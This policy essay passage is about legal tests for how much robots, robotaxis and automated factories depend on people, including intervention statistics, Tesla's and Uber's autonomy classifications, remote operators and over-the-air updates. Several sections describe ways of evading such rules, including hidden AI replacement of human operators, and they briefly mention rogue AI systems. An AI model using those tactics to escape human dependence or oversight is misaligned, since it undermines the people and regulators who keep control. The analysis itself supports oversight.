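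Much of the equipment that lets a boiler run for 72 hours between required staff checks keeps the water clean. Minerals leave scale on hot metal, which can then overheat, and oil or acid can leak in from the factory that uses the steam. Bosch's *Requirements for operation of high-pressure boiler systems without constant supervision* (2024) describes sensors that check the incoming water for hardness and the returning water for contamination. If a reading is too high, valves shut off or divert the water. Bosch also recommends automating the valve that flushes out concentrated salts, because otherwise somebody may have to open it several times a day.

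British guidance also allows longer gaps between staff visits when a boiler has more monitoring. A version in PAPERmaking! (2019) calls for a boiler operator to visit at least once a day, or every 72 hours if the boiler has additional monitoring and a remote center can watch it. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), which isn't legally binding, tells owners to review the boiler's design and their risk assessment before they reduce supervision.

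Austria went further by making the boiler enforce the limit. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Automatisierter Betrieb von Dampfkesseln* (2012), an ordinance on automated boilers, the attendant must check the results of the safety tests. If a boiler runs for 72 hours without this check, it must signal a fault and shut itself down within two more hours. After a safety shutdown, someone has to unlock the heating on site. The owner must also keep a tamper-proof logbook. A monthly test that physically triggers each limiter can replace the 72-hour check.

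These rules show that a limit on hours without people can work as law. The clock starts at a definite event, an inspector can look at the sensors that justify the longer period, and a timer doesn't need to trust the owner's account. A legislature could copy most of this for robot factories. (Ships' engine rooms also run unattended, as a later section describes.)

But the Austrian boiler stops at hour 74 because the law requires it to, and it might otherwise run for weeks. Like the shutdown button in the previous section, the timer creates a need for people that a capable robot could remove. The rules also don't require anyone to find out how long a boiler would last with nobody there, and a law about human dependence would need that information.

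### What 300 hours without help can prove

Suppose an inspector watches a robot work for 300 hours and nobody has to help it. The robot might need help very rarely, or it might have needed none in those hours by chance. If interventions happen at random at a steady rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*).

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the inspector can ask which rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

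e^(−300*λ*) = 0.05
*λ* = ln(20) / 300 ≈ 3 / 300 = 0.01

At 95% confidence, 300 hours without an intervention rule out only rates above about one intervention per 100 hours. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3 divided by the number of hours observed.

| Claim about the robot | Clean hours needed | Time for one robot working nonstop |
|---|---|---|
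| Needs help less than once in 100 hours | 300 | 12.5 days |
| Needs help less than once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| Needs help less than once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |

FANUC's reported 30-day unattended run looks less impressive by this standard, because it is consistent with a system that needs somebody every ten days on average. Similarly, Cruise reported no disengagements in the last three months of 2020 and an average of more than 60,000 miles per disengagement over the second half of the year. Unless its cars drove at least 180,000 miles in those three months, the absence of disengagements doesn't show that their rate had fallen below one per 60,000 miles.

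Testing many robots at once is faster, since a hundred robots can accumulate 30,000 hours in 12.5 days. But this works only if the rate is steady, and running each robot for 300 hours won't reveal an elbow motor that wears out after 2,000.

A single intervention also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. One intervention in 300 hours is consistent, at 90% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 63 hours to one in about 5,800 hours.

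In a legal dispute, the result could depend on which side has the burden of proof. For example, a law might restrict robots that need help less than once in 1,000 hours. To prove at 95% confidence that a robot is restricted, the regulator would need 3,000 hours without an intervention. If the owner had to prove at the same confidence level that the robot is exempt, two interventions in 300 hours would be enough, and a worker could cause both by pressing the pause button.

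### Figures from factory robots

Robot makers publish little data that an inspector could use in these formulas. One of the more detailed accounts comes from Figure, an American company that tested humanoids at a BMW plant in South Carolina. In November 2025 it reported that the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet metal parts. It gave zero interventions per shift as a goal, not a measured result.

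Even if nobody had intervened in all that time, the rule of three would only show that the robots needed help less often than about once in 417 hours, or once in 42 ten-hour shifts. Figure also said the forearm was the part that failed most often. If a technician replaces a forearm between shifts, the count of interventions per shift can stay at zero while the robot still depends on the technician.

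California's experience suggests that to use robot makers' intervention rates, a regulator would first need to define an intervention, require companies to include repairs and remote help, and collect the hours worked in each kind of job.

### How spare machines lengthen a run

Unattended runtime has a different statistical problem, which appears once a site has more than one machine. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 robots, and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours. That is more than a year of nonstop work, so the robots are quite reliable. With 1,000 of them, though, one fails every 10 hours. If the factory has 50 spares and no way to repair anything, it can keep all 1,000 places filled for about 500 hours, or three weeks:

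runtime ≈ spares × hours between failures / robots needed = 50 × 10,000 / 1,000 = 500 hours

The owner can lengthen the run to 2,500 hours, about 104 days, in several ways:

| Change to the factory | Spares | Hours between failures | Failures that robots repair | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10,000 | None | 500 hours |
| Buy 200 more spares | 250 | 10,000 | None | 2,500 hours |
| Use sturdier robots | 50 | 50,000 | None | 2,500 hours |
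| Let robots do most repairs | 50 | 10,000 | Four in five | 2,500 hours |

All three changes would let the factory pass a 90-day test at full output, but only the last makes it more self-sufficient. Filling a warehouse with spare robots just postpones the need for people, and even the last change requires somebody to supply parts for the repairs.

An inspector could tell these factories apart by recording failures, repairs and the spares left at the end. Over 2,500 hours, the factory with extra spares would have about 250 failures and no repairs. The one with sturdier robots would have about 50 failures, and the one that repaired itself would have 250 failures and 200 repairs.

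If a law allows reduced output, the owner may not need any spares. Without them, about 81% of the robots would still work after 90 days, and half would still work after 289 days. Like the data center in the previous section, the factory could pass a 90-day test at half output without any repairs.

The formula also assumes that robots fail independently. During the blackout, however, dark traffic signals caused many of Waymo's cars to stop at once. A faulty software update could also use up all 50 spares in an afternoon, and a long run before the update would not reveal that risk.

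### Which measure for a machine, a fleet or a facility?

For a single machine, the intervention rate is a better measure than hours without staff, because the length of one run depends too much on luck. A log covering thousands of hours shows how often the machine needs help and what kind. The log should cover a stated set of jobs and conditions and include the minutes people spent on each intervention, so that pressing a restart button doesn't count the same as rebuilding an arm.

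Fleets produce enough data for quite precise rates, since 1,000 robots work 3,000 hours in a morning. The most useful figure would be hours of human work, including repairs and remote help, per 1,000 robot hours. The owner should also report the number of spares, because if human work and spares both fall, the fleet may only be using up its reserves.

Unattended runtime is a better measure than interventions for a whole facility, because the total number of interventions on its machines doesn't show whether the facility would stop without staff. A factory might keep running through 400 jammed grippers in a month, then shut down because one transformer failed. The regulator would have to set the minimum output and the permitted stock of spares in advance, and count any remote help as ending the run. Few owners will already have a 90-day record of unattended running, because a company that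 employs mechanics has no reason to keep them out of the building for three months, so the regulator would usually have to order a trial.

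## How have self-driving companies avoided rules by choosing a lower level?

When a legal duty depends on how autonomous a machine is, its maker has a reason to describe it as less autonomous. In California, Uber and Tesla both put cars on public roads that could steer and brake by themselves in city traffic, but argued that the cars weren't legally autonomous because a person had to watch them. Uber backed down after a week, but Tesla's argument has lasted for years.

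### The definition both companies used

California's 2012 law covers cars with technology that can "drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It excludes driver-assistance systems that are "not capable, collectively or singularly, of driving the vehicle" without someone controlling or monitoring it. Tesla (2026) has quoted this exclusion to state regulators.

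A company needs a DMV permit to test an autonomous vehicle on public roads. Unless the company has a special permit for driverless testing, someone must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over. An unfinished car needs this person because it can't yet drive safely alone. But read literally, the definition of an autonomous vehicle doesn't cover a car that needs monitoring, so its maker would need no permit. The rules for testing with a driver would then apply only to cars that don't need one.

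### Uber's week in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with a person behind the wheel, but it had no test permit. The DMV told Uber the same day that the service was illegal, in a letter reproduced in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016). The department said that 20 companies already had permits, covering 130 cars, and threatened to go to court.

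Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving program, replied that the cars couldn't drive without monitoring and so fell outside the definition. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needed no permit. He also complained that the DMV had known about Uber's cars for over a month, and denied that he was exploiting a loophole.

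His best point was the comparison with Autopilot, since both kinds of car needed an attentive driver but the DMV regulated only Uber's. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith saw two differences, which he recalls in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*. Uber called its cars self-driving and had put them on the road to develop the technology, whereas Tesla owners mainly wanted to get somewhere. But the statutory definition doesn't mention what a car is called or why it is being driven.

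In *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, state lawyers Neri and Tigno (2016) threatened on December 16 to seek an injunction. Uber suspended the service on December 21 after meeting state officials (Fortune, 2016). By March it was talking to the DMV about applying for a permit (Fortune, 2017). The dispute ended before a court could decide what the definition meant, so Tesla could still make the same argument.

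### Tesla's Level 2 claim

Tesla already had a California test permit in 2017, but when it later gave selected customers a trial version of its Full Self-Driving software, it told the DMV that the system was only Level 2. The customers therefore counted as ordinary drivers. A higher level would have required Tesla to train them as test drivers and to report crashes and disengagements.

Widen and Koopman (2021) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* that the system qualified as Level 3 or 4 and that Tesla avoided stricter oversight by choosing the system's classification itself. They also argued that using customers as testers broke California's rules, and they wanted Tesla and the DMV to work together to qualify those customers as legal test drivers.

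Under SAE's design-intent rule, a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) quotes Tesla's website as advertising a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". If Tesla meant that literally, it was designing a Level 4 system, even if the version on the road still needed a driver's help.

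Smith distinguishes between a system's aspirational level, which is what its developer hopes it can eventually achieve, and its functional level, which is what the developer assumes it can do now. Smith agrees that Full Self-Driving was functionally driver assistance, but its aspirational level was higher, and Tesla was using customers to help the system reach that level.

To fit this into the statute, Smith suggests that a system can have the capability to drive without monitoring before it can do so safely, much as some children can drive a car, but not safely. This reading gives the test permit something to apply to. It could also cover much ordinary driver assistance, since many highway systems can hold a lane for a while with nobody watching. The reading therefore probably works only if the developer's goal counts too.

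Tesla's best reply is that its cars do need a driver. In its 2026 filing, Tesla stresses that at Level 2 the driver decides when to switch the system on and off, and even Smith accepts that the software requires supervision. It is also somewhat odd to regulate a car by what its maker hopes a later version will do, because that version may be years away. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that Tesla now plans to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027.

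The state has had little evidence to check Tesla's claim against. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) shows how much some owners use the system, but not how often they have to step in. Disengagement reports might have helped, but Tesla's Level 2 classification exempted it from filing them for customers' cars.

### A ruling about names

In January 2022, the California DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether Tesla's software belonged under the autonomous vehicle rules. *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (Shekhawat and Kalia, 2022) lists recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations among the department's reasons. Four years later, Tesla was still telling regulators that the software was Level 2.

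The DMV had more success challenging Tesla's product names. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years, a complaint similar to Uber's. Electrek (2026) reports that a judge sided with the DMV and wrote that Tesla's naming followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

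The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to avoid any suspension. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it then dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla would keep its licenses.

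None of this changed the system's level, and it may have helped Tesla's case for Level 2. The DMV said the names were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, which is the same reason Tesla gives for not needing a permit.

Tesla also took positions that were hard to reconcile. Waymo had asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, to stop Level 2 services from calling themselves "self-driving" or "robotaxi". In its filing of February 13, 2026, Tesla called this restriction unnecessary because the DMV could already punish misleading advertising. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* describes a complaint with the same date, in which Tesla asked a court to overturn the DMV's finding that it had advertised falsely.

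Germany also objected to the name "Full Self-Driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

China has regulated more than what carmakers call their systems. In April 2025 its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems could do, and in September it published draft safety requirements for Level 2 systems. If Level 2 comes with serious duties, a company gains less by claiming it.

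### Did the 2026 rules close the gap?

The rules California adopted in April 2026 would probably defeat Uber's argument. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. Having a person on board to monitor a test vehicle and take over doesn't change its status. The DMV can also look beyond the maker's classification, using demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage.

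Tesla's argument might still work, because the same definition first requires that the vehicle "is capable of operating" without a person controlling or monitoring it, and mentions a goal only in the next sentence. Tesla could say that a car must satisfy both sentences and that its cars fail the first. A year earlier, California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explained the draft and applied the goal to driving without monitoring as well, which would have made this argument harder to make. The department also removed the driver-assistance exclusion from its regulations, but can't remove it from the statute.

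If the DMV challenged the classification, it could cite Tesla's plans for unsupervised driving as evidence of the company's goal. It could also cite what Tesla calls an autonomous rideshare service, which the company has run in Austin since June 2025. Tesla's rideshare cars in California use Full Self-Driving with a human driver.

The CPUC could regulate Level 2 rides separately. The CPUC (2025) included driver-assistance systems among the subjects when it opened its current proceeding. *Track 1A Decision*, which Commissioner Baker (2026) proposed in September 2026, covers matters such as exemptions and airports, but not Level 2.

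### Staying at 49 employees

Companies outside the car industry also try to stay below legal thresholds that would raise their costs. In France, many labor rules have applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that the country had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied this in a 2016 paper, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the rules cost the larger firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. Their main estimate of the cost to society was 3.4% of GDP, falling to 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Later research by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu suggests that some of the firms only appeared to stay small because they reported fewer workers than they employed.

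If a burden comparable to a 2.3% tax can do this, a ban on self-sufficient factories would give owners a much stronger reason to stay below the line. Under the 90-day test discussed earlier, an owner might fit a lubricant tank that runs dry on day 89 and that only a person can refill. The regulator could look more closely at plants that reported just under 90 days. It could also check owners' figures against other parties' records, such as suppliers' invoices, given the evidence of false reporting in France.

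### Token staff

Suppose a robot factory keeps six people in its control room to approve each repair before the robots carry it out. The owner says the factory can't operate without human approval, but the software could easily go ahead without it. California's rule on people in test vehicles suggests a way to look past the job title:

> A person's presence or approval does not affect whether a facility needs a license, unless the facility physically could not continue without that person's work.

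Under this approach, the six approvers don't count, whatever the owner calls them. But it disadvantages companies that keep people in charge out of caution, as SmartFactoryKL recommends. Those people would no longer help a factory avoid the license, so an owner might dismiss them. A legislature that wanted human oversight would have to require it separately.

Honest owners would also no longer be able to tell from a job title or a level number whether the law covered them. The regulator could offer binding rulings before construction, but it would need engineers to assess the plans, and owners would have to wait for a ruling.

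### One plant, several companies

The combined clause proposed earlier applies only if the machines available to a facility can do nearly all its repairs. An owner could put the production line in one company and the repair robots in another, then argue that neither company has both a factory and repair machines.

The usual remedy is aggregation, or treating the companies as one. Sanders's data center bill does this for connected sites under common control. The California DMV drafted a similar clause for makers of autonomous vehicles in its *Express Terms* (2026) but left it out of the adopted rules. The DMV says it returned to the existing definition of a manufacturer after stakeholders commented.

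Common control wouldn't cover two independent companies that had simply signed a long contract. A stricter clause could deal with that:

> Sites and equipment count as one facility if they are under common control, or if one of them exists mainly to supply or repair another.

But this could cover an independent repair business just because one factory was its biggest customer. The business might have to disclose its financial records and share responsibility for a plant it didn't run. Requiring only the factory's operator to apply for the license would be fairer, but the operator would then need information that its supplier might refuse to share. The CPUC's inspection powers offer a partial solution because they cover the records of affiliated companies and of anyone who controls a carrier.

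### Work moved to contractors

A plant might dismiss its 40 mechanics and buy repairs from a contractor that hires the same people. A count of the plant's employees would then miss them, as at data centers. If the contractor later replaces them with robots, its invoices will still list repair services. The plant can then truthfully report that it relies on an outside company for repairs, even though no human mechanics do the work.

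The regulator should therefore count hours of human work no matter who pays for them, and require contractors to record whether a person or a machine did each job. California's rules for commercial robotaxi services, contained in a companion *Order to Adopt*, already group a manufacturer's "employees, contractors, or designees" together.

Paperwork is the main drawback. A two-person pump repair business would have to log every visit to a covered plant and might stop serving such plants. Exempting short visits would help, but the logs would then omit rare, essential ones such as the turbine specialist's.

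### A robust plant described as fragile

A factory owner could also make Tesla's argument, saying that the robots break down constantly and technicians have to watch them. This might be true, but the owner writes the operating manual and could make the robots seem to need people by requiring a daily human inspection that the machines don't need.

The owner knows much more about the machines than an inspector does, so a law could make the owner prove the point:

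> If the machines available to a facility can do most kinds of repair it needs, the facility needs a license unless its operator proves that it would stop without human work.

This presumption against the operator would work better for licenses than for criminal penalties, because American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime. The regulator could also use what the company tells other people as evidence, as the DMV did with Tesla's website. For example, an operator would find it harder to convince the regulator that a factory needs 40 mechanics if it had promised investors that the same factory would have no staff.

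A company whose robots really are unreliable would bear most of the cost. It would have to pay for records and perhaps a trial, and it could lose production while proving that the robots are unreliable. Startups that exaggerate their robots' abilities to attract investors might also need licenses for machines that barely work.

The presumption would achieve little if the operator could satisfy it with a log of interventions, since workers can easily cause interventions on purpose. The operator should instead have to show what failed, which part a person replaced, and why the available robots couldn't have replaced it.

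## What do remote operators and software updates do to a classification?

Tesla's choice of a lower level changed only how the law treated its cars. A company can also make a machine much less dependent on people in ways that an inspector beside it would not see. The company could replace the machine's remote operators with software, or install a new program on the machine overnight.

### Three kinds of distant help

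People who help a machine from a distance do one of three jobs, depending on who controls its movement:

| Job | What the distant person does | Who controls movement |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches the machine and raises the alarm if something goes wrong | The machine |
| Remote assistance | Answers the machine's requests or suggests a path | The machine |
| Teleoperation | Steers and brakes, or moves the robot's arms | The distant person |

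Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses only remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the company's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The remote staff can't steer or brake a truck, and the truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.

Tesla's staff mostly assist too, but they can also drive. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey in a March 2026 letter that an operator can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort. The car must be stopped or moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and the operator can then drive it at up to 10. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it.

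Some tools are hard to classify, such as one that lets a specially trained Waymo worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the wheels at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training and does not count it as remote driving. But the worker decides that the car will move and roughly where it will go, so a legal definition of teleoperation would have to explicitly include or exclude the tool.

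The difference between assistance and teleoperation matters more for safety than for how much a car depends on people. A car that can't continue until someone answers a request for help depends on that person as much as one that can't continue until someone drives it.

### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars, compared with one controller for 25 trucks in Rio Tinto's Perth control room. Probably fewer than 43 cars are on the road per agent, because some of the 3,000 will be charging or parked.

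The fleet gives more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, an average of less than two minutes per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for requests.

The agents do not watch particular cars. When a car's software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a request, and the next available agent with the right training replies. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the reply usually comes within seconds, and the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

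The one-way delay between car and agent is typically 150 milliseconds for American centers and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.4 meters in 250 milliseconds. That delay could be dangerous if the agent were trying to brake for a pedestrian, but it hardly matters if the agent is advising a stopped car. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, a car would travel about 1.1 meters in that time.

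### What seven companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. All seven refused to say how often these workers intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Among the companies that gave reasons, May Mobility said the figures were not comparable between companies and could mislead people, and Waymo said they would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. California's disengagement reports suggest that May Mobility's concern is reasonable. But neither reason would prevent a company from giving the figures to a regulator in confidence.

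The report also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one.

Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Tesla gave no figure for its delay. This omission is more serious than Aurora's because Tesla's staff can drive the cars.

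All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

The missing intervention rate is the most important figure for a law about dependence. Waymo's cars drive an average of about 1,330 miles a week each. Suppose all the remote agents left, and any car that couldn't continue without an answer from one stayed where it was. If cars needed such an answer once every 1,000 miles on average, about 26% of the fleet would still be running after a week. At an average of once every 10,000 miles, about 88% would still be running.

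Waymo's staffing figures can't show which of these invented rates is closer to the real one. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle one request for every three miles the fleet drives, though they are surely not that busy. Waymo argues that the total number of requests is a poor measure of its software, and this seems right, since most requests turn out not to need an agent. A regulator should instead ask how many times a car could not have continued without a person's help.

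### Does a robotaxi have a remote driver?

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that every robotaxi has remote drivers. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* gives the example of a remote agent who tells a car what color a traffic light is, which reportedly happened before one Waymo mishap. Detecting traffic lights is part of what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, so on this view the agent was doing some of the driving.

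Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, then return to Level 4. SAE allows a car to change levels during a trip.

Waymo says its software stays in charge of the driving and treats a remote agent's answer as one more input, which it can reject. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades, and that nobody doubts the person pressing it is driving.

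The school bus case supports Koopman, because an agent's mistake affected what the car did on the road. But Level 2 does not describe the arrangement well either, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously and be ready to brake, and Waymo's agents do neither.

Koopman wants companies to be accountable for their remote staff, but this reading could help companies escape a legal limit. If a law restricted only Level 4 cars, a company could argue, much as Tesla has, that its cars sometimes operated at Level 2 and so weren't covered. A law about dependence could avoid this dispute if its test were whether the car would have stayed where it was without an answer from remote staff.

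### Humanoids that people partly control

Teleoperation is more common for humanoid robots than for robotaxis because household and factory work is more varied than driving. When the robot company 1X opened orders for its household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, it said its staff could guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

On the Foundation for American Innovation's scale, a household humanoid like this could change class several times in an afternoon, whenever a person took over or handed back control. An inspector who visited during a teleoperated session would give it the lowest class.

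Teleoperation can reduce the number of people a factory depends on, even if its robots never become more autonomous. Suppose ten factories each need a specialist mechanic for four hours a week. If the mechanics have to be there in person, the factories might employ several, because travel takes time and two machines may break down on the same day. With a suitable robot in each factory, one mechanic with a headset could cover all ten in a 40-hour week. The factories would still depend on human labor, but whoever controlled them would need only one person's cooperation.

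### Operators abroad

A robotaxi that needs an answer from a person is equally dependent on human help whether that person is in Manila or Michigan. But relying on foreign workers, like relying on imported chips, gives some protection against a rogue AI system and little against a government that runs its police robots with operators abroad.

Distance also makes a refusal easier to get around. Waymo's software automatically sends work to another center if one has an outage. This protects passengers, but it also means a strike at one center might not stop the fleet.

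A regulator usually can't inspect a building in another country without that country's permission. It could instead require the license holder to record its foreign operators' hours, and refuse to count any hours the company couldn't prove. That would probably be enough for a large company such as Waymo, but a small robot maker that hired operators through several contractors might struggle to comply.

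### When software takes the operator's seat

Remote assistance may be one of the easier human jobs to automate, because the agent looks at images and chooses a response without handling anything. Motional's letter to Markey says that path plans reviewed by its agents can also become training data that reduces the need for help. Getting around unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote sessions in 2022 and now accounts for about 6%, because its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles themselves.

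If an AI system replaced Waymo's agents, it could send the cars the same kinds of messages over the same connection, so the cars' hardware and onboard software would not have to change. The fleet would no longer need those 70 people, but it would still need the people who charge, clean and repair the cars.

The sample dependency clause would handle this case correctly because it is based on how long a facility could run with no person directing it from elsewhere. An AI operator isn't a person, so replacing the staff with one couldn't exempt the facility from the license requirement. The regulator would still have to find out about the replacement, and the company might have an incentive not to report it.

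Session records would help an inspector check whether a person answered a request. Aurora links every session to the operator's user identification, and Tesla and Waymo require operators to log in with a physical security device. These measures identify the account that gave an answer, but not whether a person was using it. The inspector could also compare the sessions with payrolls and shift schedules. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, for example, so an account that answered requests for 30 hours without a break would need an explanation.

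### A robot that changes class overnight

Suppose a manufacturer sells 500 two-armed robots on wheels to power stations, where they replace worn pumps. A technician with a headset steers each one, so the regulator approves the model as teleoperated. A year later, an over-the-air update lets the robots plan repairs themselves and contact a technician only when they get stuck, so one technician can supervise 20 of them.

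| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Robots working | 500 | 500 |
| Technicians on duty | 500 | 25 |
| Technician hours per robot hour | 1 | 0.05 |
| Class of control system | Non-autonomous | High-autonomy |

After the update, the robots have the same arms, wheels and serial numbers. If the law required a license only for high-autonomy robots, every power station operator using them would need one the next morning, possibly without knowing it. RAND's warning that a hostile update could turn robots into an army also depends on the fact that software can change what a robot does without changing its hardware, but here the manufacturer only wanted to improve its product.

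### How car regulators handle updates

UN Regulation 156 already addresses this problem for cars. Carmakers wanted to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road (Zastrow, 2021), and the regulation is meant to keep each car's software consistent with its type approval. It took effect in January 2021 (United Nations, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021). The European Union has made it part of its own approval process, but the United States does not approve car designs in advance.

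A carmaker must first get official certification for how it manages updates. It can then give each regulated system, such as the steering, a software identification number. The software company itemis explains that the carmaker must be able to show which software versions each number covers, and must assess whether each update affects the type approval. This includes updates that a mechanic installs by cable. According to Macnica's *UNECE WP.29 UN-R156 Software Update Management System (SUMS)*, the authorities must accept any update that affects the approval before the carmaker can send it out.

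The regulation covers road and farm vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to the pump robots. Extending it to robots would not be enough, because it protects only what the authorities have already approved. If they had approved a robot's brakes and steering, an update might remove the need for 475 technicians without affecting either.

To use this method, a legislature would have to make the level of autonomy part of the robot's approval. The planning software could then have its own identification number, which an inspector could read from the robot and compare with the one on file.

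### Europe's rules for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety rules for machinery, including many robots, and will apply from January 2027. Major changes to a machine, including changes to its software, count as "substantial modification". Anyone who makes such a change in the course of business takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer and must reassess the machine.

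The definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require certain new safety measures, such as guards that involve altering the safety controls.

The pump robots' update would not be a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned it. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must still cover the changes it foresees. If a power station instead installed another company's planning software, that might be a substantial modification, but only if it made the robots more dangerous to people nearby. The number of technicians the robots still need does not matter in either case.

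The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", roughly those that keep learning after sale. Their controls must not let them act outside a defined task and space. This could stop a pump robot from teaching itself to repair transformers, but a manufacturer might avoid this limit by defining the task as "maintenance". Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that users often decide what a robot does, and that a software update may require wider limits. Mahler expects future technical standards to address this.

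According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body has to assess learning systems that perform safety functions. This requirement would apply to a learned system that stops a robot arm when someone walks past, but not to one that only plans repairs.

The records may be the most useful part for measuring dependence. Machines must be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Authorities can request this log only to check that the machine meets the safety requirements, so a law about dependence would need to grant separate access to it.

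The regulation excludes most road vehicles and some household appliances, so a court might have to decide whether a humanoid robot that does laundry is a household appliance.

### The American waiver for foreign robots

The FCC's import rule put foreign robots on its Covered List. Under another FCC rule, that listing would have blocked changes even to models the agency had already authorized, including security fixes. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspends that restriction until at least January 1, 2029, for updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including those that fix security flaws or keep a robot compatible with new operating systems.

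If the pump robots were foreign, the waiver would probably not cover their planning software, because the software adds an ability instead of keeping the robots working. But the manufacturer could put the software in the same update as an urgent security fix, and the notice doesn't say how the FCC would treat such an update.

The manufacturer could also run the planning software on its own servers. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that the definition of a covered robot includes software and AI models that run remotely. It is less clear whether replacing a model on a remote server would count as changing the robot.

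The waiver also shows why a law can't simply freeze a robot's software on the day of approval. A robot that can't receive security fixes becomes easier to hijack every year. The FCC let foreign drones receive updates until 2027, then extended the deadline to 2029, and it may well extend the robots' deadline too.

### Comparing the remedies

A law could classify each robot by the highest level its hardware can support. The pump robots would then have been high-autonomy from the start, and no software update could change their class. It is hard to know what hardware can support, as the discussion of the foundation's scale showed, but teleoperation provides a partial test. If a skilled operator can replace a pump using the robot's arms, the arms are good enough and only the software is missing. The hardware may be capable of more than the operator can demonstrate, since onboard software wouldn't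 have to wait for signals from a distance.

However, this rule would restrict the robots while 500 technicians were still steering them. It might still suit a few places, such as power stations and chip plants, where it would matter most if the machines unexpectedly stopped depending on people.

Requiring a new approval after each major change would be fairer to owners, because the class would depend on what the robots actually do. Security fixes would need an exemption so they could go out immediately. The law would have to define "major", and companies could divide one large change into several small ones. If each of ten updates cut technician hours by a quarter, the number of technicians needed would fall from 500 to about 28, even if no single update seemed major. The regulator should therefore compare each new version with the one it last approved, not with the version just before it.

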